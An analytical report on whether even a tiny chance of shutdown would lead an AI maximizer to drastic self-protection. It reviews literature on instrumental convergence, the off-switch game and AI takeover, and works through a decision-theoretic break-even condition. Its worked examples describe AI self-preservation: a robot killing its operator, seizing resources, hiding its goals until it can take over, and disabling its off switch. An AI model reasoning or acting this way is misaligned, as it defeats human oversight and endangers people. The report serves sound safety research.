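# Does even a small chance of shutdown justify drastic precautions by an AI?

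## The claim and where it comes from

An AI system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off, so it has a reason to stay on, whatever the goal is. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a more general form in 2012. It underlies a long debate about whether people could shut down an advanced AI that misbehaved. Some people now make a stronger argument. They say that because no system can be completely certain it will stay on, even a tiny chance of shutdown gives it a reason to protect itself, by extreme means if necessary.

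A precaution can be "extreme" because it demands a large sacrifice from the AI, as when a system uses most of its resources on backup copies and defences, or because it does great harm to other people. A system might do terrible harm while sacrificing little, and most of the public worry is about harm. In this report, an AI *resists* when it acts to make its own shutdown less likely, and *complies* when it leaves the decision and the means of shutdown to the humans.

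### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007) aimed to show in *The Basic AI Drives* that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless. In the printed version, Omohundro (2008) opens by asking whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and answers that it will be dangerous unless its builders design it very carefully. Part of the danger is that the robot will not let people turn it off. Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a presentation, that the robot can't play chess once it is turned off or destroyed, so any action that allows this ranks very low by its own values.

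The robot in this story is a *maximizer*, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility by its own goal. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by that goal; for the robot, it could be the number of games it wins. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it stays on and none if someone unplugs it tonight, and it puts the chance of being unplugged at 1 per cent. Its expected utility is then 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990 games. If it could remove the danger completely without giving up any games, it would do so, because its expected utility would rise to 1,000. Safety alone can add at most those ten games, so a precaution that took up the time of twenty games would leave the robot worse off than doing nothing.

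The robot has an *instrumental reason* to stay on, meaning a reason to do something because it serves a further goal and not for its own sake. Fear of death plays no part in the calculation. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition allows for exceptions and for designers to counteract the drives. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a single conditional about chess, then set aside "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems.

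The argument so far gives the robot a reason to stay plugged in, but not to kill anyone. Omohundro (2013) extends it to killing in *Rational agents have universal drives*, which challenges roboticists' common reassurance that they can always unplug the machine. He writes that if the robot believes the roboticist "will persist in trying to unplug it", it will develop the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist", and will become a killer because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

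The threat in this passage is large. A person who tries to unplug the robot every day will probably succeed eventually, so blocking only today's attempt gains the robot little. Omohundro does not mention small probabilities, and his example does not support the idea that a one-in-a-million chance of being unplugged would have the same effect as a determined person's repeated attempts.

The remark about murder establishes only that the roboticist's death does not in itself lower the robot's score. Killing him could still lower it indirectly, because killing takes time and equipment and because other people may come to unplug a robot that has just killed someone. Omohundro leaves these effects out of the story, though he knew that such effects matter. In the Memphis talk he said that a self-improving system will look for "all possible vulnerabilities" in its own reasoning, including those that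 no rival yet exploits, which comes close to the spirit of the stronger version. But he added that the system will repair them "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The 2013 post includes a principle for spreading resources so that each use brings the same return at the margin. It also describes maximizers that give way under pressure. A defeated military system would accept changes to its goals rather than be completely destroyed, and a criminal one might take on law-abiding goals to avoid prison. Omohundro ends by recommending laws and enforcement for autonomous systems, which can restrain a maximizer only if it takes the consequences of defiance into account.

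### What Bostrom wrote, and what he said in interviews

Bostrom (2012) took the idea beyond chess in *The Superintelligent Will*. He proposed the *instrumental convergence thesis*: certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals (those it values for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation comes first on his list, followed by keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, perfecting technology and acquiring resources.

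His passage on self-preservation is cautiously worded. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. So even an agent that places no final value on its own survival would care about it instrumentally "to some degree" under "a fairly wide range of conditions". He adds that software can copy itself, so it may care little whether one particular copy survives, provided that something with the same goals carries on. This complication does not arise in the case of the unplugged robot.

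In the same paper's harsher conclusion, Bostrom writes that an agent whose only aim is to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and, "if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". He notes in a footnote that human beings might be such threats. "Potential" threats include ones that may never materialize. Two sentences later, though, Bostrom says the agent would turn on humanity when it expects more decimals of pi from destroying the human species than from continuing to cooperate. The agent would therefore be comparing two expected totals, and the total for attacking has to account for everything an attack would use up or put at risk.

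The comparison tends to be missing from interviews. Bostrom told Salon in August 2014, just after his book *Superintelligence* appeared, that an AI with the goal of making paper clips would make sure nobody switched it off, and "might get rid of humans right away, because they could pose a threat". In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview on Oxford University Press' blog, he again described a paperclip maker that eliminates humans to stop them from switching it off, but added that it was "powerful enough to get its way". That condition matters because an agent that is sure to win, and would lose almost nothing by fighting, has no reason to accept even a slight danger. The choice is harder for an agent that might lose, and Bostrom doesn't discuss that case in either interview.

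The last premise of the stronger version is that the danger never quite goes away. An agent that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can never raise a probability that it has set at exactly zero, however strong the evidence. A sensible agent therefore assigns zero only to what is impossible. Shutdown is possible for anything that runs on electricity, so the agent gives it a probability above zero.

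Bostrom's 2012 paper has a well-known example of where this kind of doubt can lead, though it concerns doubt about success, not shutdown. An agent has the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, then check again, and then build more equipment for further checks. Each test is much less useful than the one before, but the agent would continue, Bostrom writes, "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility". The example assumes that the agent gives up nothing relevant by using the extra resources. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests that a superintelligence might keep strengthening its defences indefinitely despite steeply declining returns, because acquiring resources in space would keep getting easier. Both examples depend on the agent giving up almost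 nothing to continue.

### Joining the pieces

The claim that *any* chance of shutdown justifies *any* precaution is a reconstruction from four ideas, and no single passage above contains all of them. The loss comes from the chess robot, the violence from the persistent roboticist, the pre-emption from Bostrom's "potential threats" and the permanent doubt from the 32 paperclips. The claim also omits the condition about drawbacks that was attached to the doubt.

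People do make this argument in nearly these terms. An article in Scientific American says that a robot instructed only to fetch coffee would have a "strong incentive" to disable its off switch or even to exterminate "anyone who might interfere". A sceptical essay on Human Progress asks whether, on this reasoning, every sufficiently rational AI would neutralize humans in advance, "just in case" they stopped it from fetching the coffee. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from a version of the worry in which AI systems will "act preemptively to preserve their own existence" under more or less any definite objective.

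The closest recent statement of the claim comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which explicitly attributes drastic action to a wish for more certainty. To be surer that humans could not shut it off, an AI might rationally end its dependence on them and then prevent them from ever disabling it. The passage concerns an AI that already has a strong goal of preserving itself, and does not derive that goal from another one, such as playing chess or fetching coffee. It also qualifies the claim with the words "if it could". An AI weaker than its makers would rationally hide its goals, and might even make a deal with them that held until it had the means to take over. The danger described is serious, but the AI's behaviour depends on its prospects of success, and a chance of shutdown is not enough by itself to produce drastic action.

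Other recent papers make only the modest claim. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that staying on is useful under a wide range of reward functions, because an agent that has shut down can no longer achieve most goals. It does not discuss tiny probabilities or extreme measures.

### The argument in numbered steps

Written out with its assumptions in view, the stronger version looks like this.

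1. Shutdown is a loss: the AI expects to achieve more of its goal if it stays on than if it shuts down.
2. If the AI complies, its chance of shutdown is never exactly zero.
3. Some way of resisting lowers that chance, even after the AI counts any shutdown that the attempt itself might provoke.
4. Resisting in this way costs the AI less, in terms of its own goal, than it saves.

Therefore a maximizer will resist, however small the chance of shutdown was to begin with.

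Almost every author states the first premise, and the second is easy to accept. The third and fourth usually go unstated or are only implied by a phrase such as "if possible" or "powerful enough to get its way". *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why an AI might manage or weaken the human power to override it, is an exception. It says that a lower chance of override is always of value to the agent, but gives the agent an incentive only where some available action reduces that chance "at net-positive expected value". Where no such action exists, the paper calls what remains "a regret".

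Given the third and fourth premises, the second adds very little to the argument. It implies that some danger of shutdown remains, but not that resisting would reduce it. It also applies equally to an AI that has resisted, which still faces hardware faults, human retaliation and errors in its own plan. If no probability is ever exactly zero, drastic action cannot guarantee that the AI avoids shutdown either. The AI would only replace one chance of shutdown with another, and it would lose something in doing so.

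The conclusion is also weaker than the slogan because it doesn't specify how the maximizer would resist. A maximizer compares all its options, so a drastic measure has to be better than complying and better than every milder form of resistance, such as keeping a spare copy or asking its operators to reconsider. If an agent can protect itself with a backup, attacking its makers would have to add enough further safety, or bring enough other advantages, to outweigh the additional trouble and risk.

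In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad lays out the orthodox argument in three steps: self-preservation would help with a wide range of goals; agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue it; and so they are likely to avoid shutdown. He objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what humans want, and that what serves one goal need not serve the whole set. He adds that in the cases that matter most, the AI's continued operation would lead to catastrophe, which would set back many of the goals an agent might have.

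*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that power can be useful for a goal without agents pursuing it, and that agents can pursue it without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

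A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the chess robot has no such scruples. But this reply limits the argument to agents that resemble the robot, and whether a given AI does is a factual question. If an AI gives weight to human welfare or to its operators' wishes, harming people counts against its own goal, and Thorstad's objection becomes a doubt about the fourth premise. If the AI takes a request to shut down as evidence that its continued operation would do damage, the first premise is also in doubt. Neither doubt applies to a robot that cares only about chess. For that robot, the argument depends on how much resisting shutdown would set back its chess and how likely resistance is to succeed.

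To judge the argument for a particular AI, one first has to know whether it behaves like a maximizer and, if so, what it maximizes. One then has to know how much more of its goal it expects to achieve by staying on, which depends on how far into the future the goal reaches and whether a copy or successor would carry on the work. It also matters how much resisting would set back its goal, including through harm to others if the goal counts such harm, and how likely shutdown is if the AI complies and if it resists. Successful resistance might also bring the AI something besides survival, such as control of more computers, which can make resisting attractive even when the chance of shutdown is small. All of these have to be the AI's own estimates, because a maximizer acts on what it believes. If it wrongly believes that it can disable an off switch unnoticed, it may try, and people who know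 better will misjudge it if they use their own odds.

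## Writing the choice down

A short calculation from the AI's own estimates shows how much danger would justify a given amount of resistance. It assumes the AI chooses once, between complying and one way of resisting. The derivation and worked figures below are this report's own, except where the text cites a source.

### The break-even condition

Set the value of being shut down at zero and measure everything else from there, in units of the AI's goal. For the chess robot, one unit is one game won. Let *V* be how much more the AI expects to achieve if it stays on than if it shuts down, and let *p* be the chance of shutdown if it complies. A compliant AI stays on with probability 1 − p, so the expected utility of complying is

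(1 − p)V.

If the AI resists, its chance of shutdown is *q*. This covers whatever remains of the original danger as well as any shutdown that the attempt itself provokes. Resisting also costs the AI *C* in its own goal, whether or not it works: the robot may spend time on its defences that it could have spent on chess. Finally, successful resistance may bring a side gain, *G*, on top of staying on, such as control of more computers. The expected utility of resisting is therefore

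(1 − q)(V + G) − C.

A maximizer resists when the second figure is larger than the first. Subtracting (1 − p)V from both and collecting the terms gives the condition

(p − q)V + (1 − q)G > C.

The first term is the value of protection: the fall in the chance of shutdown, times what a shutdown would lose. The second is the side gain, reduced by the chance that the AI won't be running to use it. Without a side gain, dividing by V leaves p > q + C/V, so the break-even chance of shutdown is

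p = q + C/V.

C/V is the share of the stakes that resistance uses up. A robot that gives up 10 games to protect 1,000 has a C/V of 1 per cent.

If C and q are both zero, the break-even point is zero, and any positive chance of shutdown is enough. The claim about tiny chances is therefore correct for an AI that can protect itself without losing anything or risking shutdown. The claim is persuasive mostly because of what happens as V, the amount the AI has to lose, grows. If C is fixed, C/V shrinks towards zero, but q stays the same because it is a probability that doesn't depend on the stakes. Large stakes can therefore outweigh C, but not the risk that resistance leads to shutdown. If that risk is as high as the risk of shutdown from complying, no value of V is large enough to make resistance worthwhile as protection.

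Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, reached a similar conclusion without this notation. He argued that an AI which could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less dangerous both because it is less likely to win a conflict and because it therefore has less motive to start one.

### A worked example

A robot with 1,000 games ahead of it and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown will give up at most 10 games for perfect protection. With a million games ahead of it, the robot will give up as many as 10,000, a thousand times more, even though the chance of shutdown is the same.

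Now suppose that resisting carries a 2 per cent chance of shutdown. On average, the robot with 1,000 games ahead of it would lose 10 more games by resisting than by complying, and the robot with a million would lose 10,000 more. Both therefore comply, even if resisting has no other drawback, and the robot with more games ahead has the stronger reason to do so.

The table gives the largest number of games a robot would give up to resist when resisting brings no other benefit. Where the figure is negative, the robot complies even if it would lose no games by resisting.

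| Games at stake (V) | Chance of shutdown if it complies (p) | q = 0 | q = 0.5% | q = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 5 | −10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 | −10,000 |
| 1,000 | one in a million | 0.001 | −4.999 | −19.999 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a million | 1 | −4,999 | −19,999 |

If the chance of shutdown is one in a million, perfect protection is worth only one game to a robot with a million games ahead of it. The robot would need ten billion games at stake to justify giving up 10,000 for that protection. Some goals might have stakes that large, but a goal that the AI can complete, or one whose value is capped, would not. If resisting shutdown carries a risk of half a per cent, a one-in-a-million danger doesn't justify it, whatever the stakes.

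### Other ways to resist, and other ways to fail

The condition covers only one form of resistance, and a milder one may be available. Omohundro expects the chess robot to protect itself in part by storing its data redundantly and in several places. Suppose the robot gives up 1 game to make a spare copy, which cuts the chance of losing its 1,000 games from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Its expected loss falls from 10 games to 1, a saving of 9 games for the 1 it gave up. An attack on the operators could then save at most 1 more game on average, and only if the attack created no new danger.

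The condition also treats shutdown as equally bad whether the AI complied or resisted, which may be wrong. Operators who defeat an attack might also delete the robot's copies or train its successor to play checkers. Any such extra loss, multiplied by its probability, counts against resisting.

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best plan for gaining or keeping power in ways that people did not intend, with its best option that is not rogue. The comparison depends on how much the AI dislikes failure, how much it wants what success would bring, how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it thinks success is, and how satisfied it would be with not going rogue at all. The consequences of failure can be mild as well as severe, since a failed attempt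 may go unnoticed.

### Comparing resistance with the wrong thing

The choice is between resisting and being switched off only if shutdown is otherwise certain, with p equal to 1, though people often describe it that way. An AI in that position has reason to try almost anything. Suppose an attempt to escape has a 90 per cent chance of ending in shutdown. A robot that is otherwise certain to lose its 1,000 games would give up as many as 100 games to make the attempt, because a tenth of 1,000 is better than nothing. If the robot's chance of shutdown is only 1 per cent, it would lose 890 games on average by making the same attempt, on top of any it gave up to make it. In Omohundro's example, the roboticist's persistence brings p close to 1, so the robot has little to lose by fighting.

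Leaving out q is a subtler mistake, because even an openly stated omission can mislead people who remember only the model's conclusion. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares an AI that cooperates with one that seizes control from humans. His model includes a chance p of shutdown at every step and a one-time penalty C for confrontation. For simplicity, he assumes that confrontation always succeeds. He concludes that for a patient enough agent, confrontation can be the better choice even with "a tiny p" and "a quite large C". This is correct within the model and matches the break-even condition with q set to zero.

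Even here, the AI will fight shutdown only if it doesn't have to give up too much reward. In one of Saklakov's examples, a patient agent faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step. It will fight if that means losing less than about 49 steps' worth of reward, but not if it means losing 50. Elsewhere in the paper he writes that a misaligned AI would want to avoid shutdown "at virtually any cost", a stronger claim than his arithmetic supports. He also accepts that human controls could remove the incentive to fight by making success unlikely, though his formulas have no term for this.

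Saklakov's agent either confronts humans at once or never does. He notes that the analysis would become more complex if waiting made success more likely or reduced the losses involved, and the same limit applies to the one-time choice above. An AI that complies because q is higher than p may be waiting for q to fall, so its compliance today is poor evidence of what it would do if its prospects improved.

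A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also assumes a favourable q. The agent in the theorem can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or choose an action called Prevent. By definition, Prevent makes the button less likely to be pressed, so q is below p. Thornley also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that expects to do better with the button unpressed will then reliably choose Prevent. The theorem does not address whether a real AI has such an action available.

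Carlsmith has an explanation for why the argument so often leaves out failure. Much of the classic literature is about a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it is far enough ahead of everyone else to take over the world. If it can do so very easily and in many different ways, it has little reason to worry about failing and can choose a way that avoids anything it objects to doing. In the notation above, q is close to zero and C may be small too, so even a slight benefit from taking over can be enough. Carlsmith thinks an AI might plausibly reach this position, but he does not think the argument carries over to AIs that have not.

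### Drastic for the AI, or drastic for people

C measures only what the AI loses, judged by its own goal. Harm to people counts only if the goal gives weight to it or its consequences set the goal back. For an AI whose goal ignores human welfare, Saklakov notes, the loss from confrontation could be "purely technical", such as resources lost in a conflict. A precaution can therefore be ruinous for the AI but harmless to everyone else, or the reverse.

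Suppose the robot with 1,000 games ahead of it has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down, so it would lose 10 games on average. It could remove this danger without hurting anyone by giving 900 games' worth of computing time to backup systems, but it won't, because it would give up far more games than it saved. Now suppose it could remove the same danger by killing the one person who might unplug it, that this would take the time of one game, and that nobody would ever find out or respond. The robot would kill him, because it would gain 9 games on average and, as Omohundro pointed out, the chess goal gives murder no negative weight.

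The argument is strongest for a terrible act that barely sets back the AI's own goal and is very unlikely to backfire. A small chance of shutdown can lead a maximizer to commit such an act, but not to devote most of its resources to its own safety. When people say that an AI would go to any lengths to avoid shutdown, they usually have the harm in mind, which may matter little to the AI's goal. In the robot example, if the robot thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that killing the man will lead others to shut it down, it leaves him alone, even though it doesn't care about him at all.

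Giving harm some weight in the robot's goal helps, but the weight can be too small when more games are at stake. Suppose the designers make a killing count as 5,000 lost games. A robot with 1,000 games at stake would not kill even to prevent certain shutdown. But if it had a million games at stake and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, a killing that was sure to prevent shutdown would save 10,000 games on average. That is more than the 5,000-game penalty, so the robot would kill.

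In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad names two kinds of misalignment severe enough to produce such results. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent gives far too little negative weight to humans losing control of their future. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values its other goals so highly that achievable amounts of them outweigh that loss. The chess robot with no penalty for murder is a small-scale example of underweighting, and the robot with a million games at stake illustrates swamping. Thorstad argues that ordinary misalignment gives no reason to expect either. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that flaw would not make it willing to disempower anyone.

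Saklakov avoids both problems by definition. His "aligned" agent faces a penalty for confrontation greater than anything it could gain, so it never fights, however likely shutdown is. A fixed penalty works only while the stakes stay below a certain size, so a designer who relied on one would have to know how large V could become.

### Protection and gain

A takeover could also bring an AI more computers, energy and raw materials. The side-gain term in the condition, (1 − q)G, does not contain p, so an AI might resist even if nobody was ever going to switch it off. This happens when

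(1 − q)G > C + qV,

that is, when the expected gain is worth more than the cost plus the danger that the attempt creates. Setting p to zero is therefore a useful test. If the AI would still attack, then the chance of shutdown isn't what makes attacking worthwhile.

The robot from the earlier example has 1,000 games at stake, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown if it complies and a 2 per cent chance if it resists. If resisting has no other downside, it loses the robot 10 more games on average than complying, so the robot complies. If a successful takeover would also bring enough computing power to win 100 extra games, resisting comes out 88 games ahead. If the operators then promise never to switch the robot off, and it believes them completely, resisting still comes out 78 games ahead. Removing the danger of shutdown only slightly reduces the advantage of resisting, because nearly all the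 robot's reason to take over came from the extra computing power.

Bostrom's paperclip example contains both motives. In an interview on Oxford University Press' blog, also carried by the Oxford Martin School, he says the AI might want to stop humans from switching it off and to use the atoms in their bodies for paperclips. He gives the same two reasons in an interview with Noema, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. The first reason is protection, which depends on p. The second is gain, which would apply equally to humans who had no means of switching the AI off. Someone who hears the two together may attribute to the small chance of shutdown a conclusion that the AI's use for the atoms could support on its own.

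The Noema interviewer asks whether a limited goal would help, such as making 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replies that the AI would then try to maximize the probability of making exactly that number. Such a goal removes most of the side gain, because the AI has no use for more atoms than a thousand paperclips require. Protection is then almost the only reason to eliminate anyone, and it justifies the attempt only if the AI is confident that trying would make failure less likely.

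Omohundro's 2013 post discusses self-protection and resource acquisition under separate headings. The chess robot protects itself because someone may unplug it, but it breaks into computers and robs banks to get more processing power and money for chess books and tutors. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also appeals to gain. It argues that a superintelligence would prefer to have as few rivals as possible because sharing the universe would leave it fewer resources for its open-ended preferences. This may be a good reason to fear such a system, but it would apply equally if the chance of shutdown were zero.

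Resources can also protect an AI, for instance by letting it run more copies, so they are easy to count twice. Any reduction in the chance of shutdown belongs in q, and only what the resources add to the goal beyond that, such as extra games won, belongs in G. Counting the same computers in full under both makes resistance look better than it is.

An AI that stands to gain a lot from disempowering humanity still might not try. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that disempowering humanity would have expected downsides as well as benefits for most goals, and that an advanced AI should not be expected to try if the downsides are greater. The AI might also find that working directly on its goal achieves more than seeking power first.

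One of Carlsmith's examples shows how demanding the comparison can be. An employee is thinking of hacking her company's payment system to steal 10 million dollars. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false identity. Her job is not in danger in this version, so she wouldn't be stealing to protect it. If being caught would mean losing everything she values about her present life, the condition with p at zero and q at one half requires a successful theft to be worth more than twice that life, even before she counts the downside for her of lying and stealing. The theft could be worth less if some failures went unnoticed, as Carlsmith allows. Many employees would turn down that bet even though they could use 10 million dollars.

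Protection and gain also call for different remedies. Shulman suggests building systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by successful aggression. These measures reduce the side gain from a takeover or make complying more valuable. A promise not to switch the AI off lowers only p, so an AI that wants the computers would still have that reason to take over.

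## Judging how much staying on is worth to the AI

V is how much of its goal the AI expects to achieve if it keeps running, minus how much it expects to come about if it stops. For the chess robot, the second amount was zero because nobody else was going to play its games. Other goals can make progress without the AI. If an AI expects its goal to go better once it has stopped, V is negative and the AI has a reason to shut down.

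### Goals that can do without the AI

*The Veto Variable* argues that V must be positive if the AI's goal needs it to keep running for some time, because stopping early lowers what the AI achieves. This holds for any utility function that ranks more of the goal above less. The paper contrasts this result with that of the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who considered agents with randomly selected desires and thought such an agent had at most an even chance of acting to promote its own survival. The two results are compatible, since a randomly selected desire may have nothing to do with whether the agent survives. Estimating V therefore requires looking at the particular goal.

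Some goals are complete once a task is done. A robot playing a 20-game match can lose at most 20 wins if it is shut down at the start, and none if it is shut down after the last game. An AI may still doubt that it has finished, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. If that agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it has finished, further checks can add at most 0.1 per cent of the goal's full value. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, perfect protection would be worth at most one hundred-thousandth of that value.

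But a limited goal can shrink C as well as V. A robot that cares only about delivering one cup of coffee gives no weight to money, electricity or other people's property, so it would use up any amount of them to raise the chance of delivery from 99 to 99.1 per cent. Its only reason to avoid a drastic measure is the chance that the measure will stop the coffee from arriving.

The sceptical essay on Human Progress recommends goals that apply only while the AI is running and that remain subject to further instructions. Whether such goals still give the AI a reason to stay on depends on how its designers score it. A robot that tries to win as many games as it can while running will still win more if it runs for longer. If its score is the share of its games that it wins, it loses nothing by stopping, and a robot with a perfect record would have a reason to stop, because another game could only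 lower its score. The essay also points out that no chess engine resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. But a chess engine chooses only among moves on the board, none of which affects its power supply, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a robot that could reach the plug.

A successor can also reduce V. Suppose the chess robot's goal counts every game won, whichever program wins it. The robot has 1,000 wins ahead of it, and the operators plan to replace it with a program that would win 950. V is then 50, and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown justifies giving up half a win to avoid it. If the replacement would win 1,100 games, V is −100 and the robot does better by letting the operators replace it. V returns to 1,000 if the replacement plays checkers instead, or if the robot's goal counts only its own wins. V also depends on how likely the robot thinks a replacement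 is. If it sees an 80 per cent chance of an equally good replacement and a 20 per cent chance of none, V is 200.

Thorstad cites an experiment that seems to fit this reasoning. Researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading AI models that the shutdown would wipe them out and make way for a more capable system, and the models stopped resisting. But they also stopped when the researchers merely explained how to comply, so the prospect of a successor may not have been the reason.

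### The off-switch game

An AI that wants what people want has another reason to accept shutdown, because people may switch it off after noticing something it has missed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea simply. A robot is considering an action on behalf of a human. It aims to do what is best for her but doesn't know how good the action would be. She can't write down all her preferences, but she can judge this action when she sees it. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch.

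Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, and that she always judges it correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 units more to the robot than acting, because the human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The robot would therefore give up as much as 4 units to prevent someone from removing its off switch.

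Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the human judges correctly. Waiting beats acting by the expected losses she prevents (here 0.4 × 10 = 4), and it beats switching off by the expected gains she allows (0.6 × 10 = 6). Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good should wait, because acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

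In the break-even condition, V should be the action's value in the cases where the human switches the robot off, which is −10 in this model. It is easy to use the action's average value of 2 instead, but that would be right only if she pressed the switch at random. With p at 40 per cent, removing the switch changes the robot's expected utility by 0.4 × (−10) = −4, which is the difference between acting and waiting in the table.

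Lightning differs from the off switch, as the paper notes, because it is as likely to strike when the action is good as when it is bad. A strike loses the robot 2 units on average, so the robot has a reason to install a lightning rod even though it also has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

### When the human may be wrong

Now suppose the human misjudges the action with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

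0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 5 to the robot. At 40 per cent it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and beyond that the robot does better to bypass her. That 40 per cent is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the robot should leave the decision to whichever of them is less likely to be wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is right will therefore defer only to a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

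A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that the robot in its model never disables its switch when the human is fully rational, but with a less than rational human keeps the switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the problem for any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

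When mistakes differ in size, an AI can do better not to ask a human even if the human's signals are misleading much less often than the AI is wrong. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant called Rob deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an Alice who always signals her real preference is worth 40.5. If the chance of a misleading signal rises above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better not to ask. Booking without asking has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but a wrong booking leaves Alice worse off by only 5 on average, whereas a mistaken refusal leaves her worse off by 45.

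Reversing the stakes reverses the effect. If an action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50, acting at once is worth 4 on average, and waiting for the human's decision is better as long as the human errs less than about 36 per cent of the time. So deference is most robust to human error when the AI's mistakes would be much worse than a missed opportunity, provided that the AI knows this.

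Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, an assumption that supports deference more than a constant error rate does. They still find cases where the robot should not defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

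Neth shows that an AI that values advice may still not follow it. If 2 per cent of Alice's signals are misleading, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40, but hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book regardless of her answer. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may prefer not to hear her answer at all, since it might be misleading.

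The human may also lack information that the AI has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant with some code for deleting files. The code works on only one of two versions of an operating system, old or new. Only the human knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. Running matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new system fails harmlessly and is worth −1, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth −5.

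If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on the old system and approve on the new, for an average payoff of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. So even though the human is rational and the assistant wants what she wants, their best joint plan has the assistant act without asking her half the time. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a rational human who knows everything it knows. If she knows less than that, giving her more information can sometimes make the AI defer less.

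A fault in the AI's model of human values is more dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the framework behind the off-switch game and gives the example of an AI that can't tell which of two equally likely situations it is in. An action is worth 2 to the human in one situation and −50 in the other. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the AI's reward function, which makes the AI count the harm as a large gain. The faulty AI still doesn't know which situation it is in, but it disobeys an order to shut down because it believes the action is good in both. There is only a 5 per cent chance that the AI is faulty and the action is harmful, but this possibility lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5, more than the 2 she could gain at best.

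Uncertainty about human wishes therefore helps only if the AI is uncertain about the right things. Designers also can't add unlimited uncertainty, because an AI that is too unsure of what people want is less useful to them. In the original game, the robot faces no penalty for disabling the switch, and the human is its only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch first, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

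### A shutdown request as evidence

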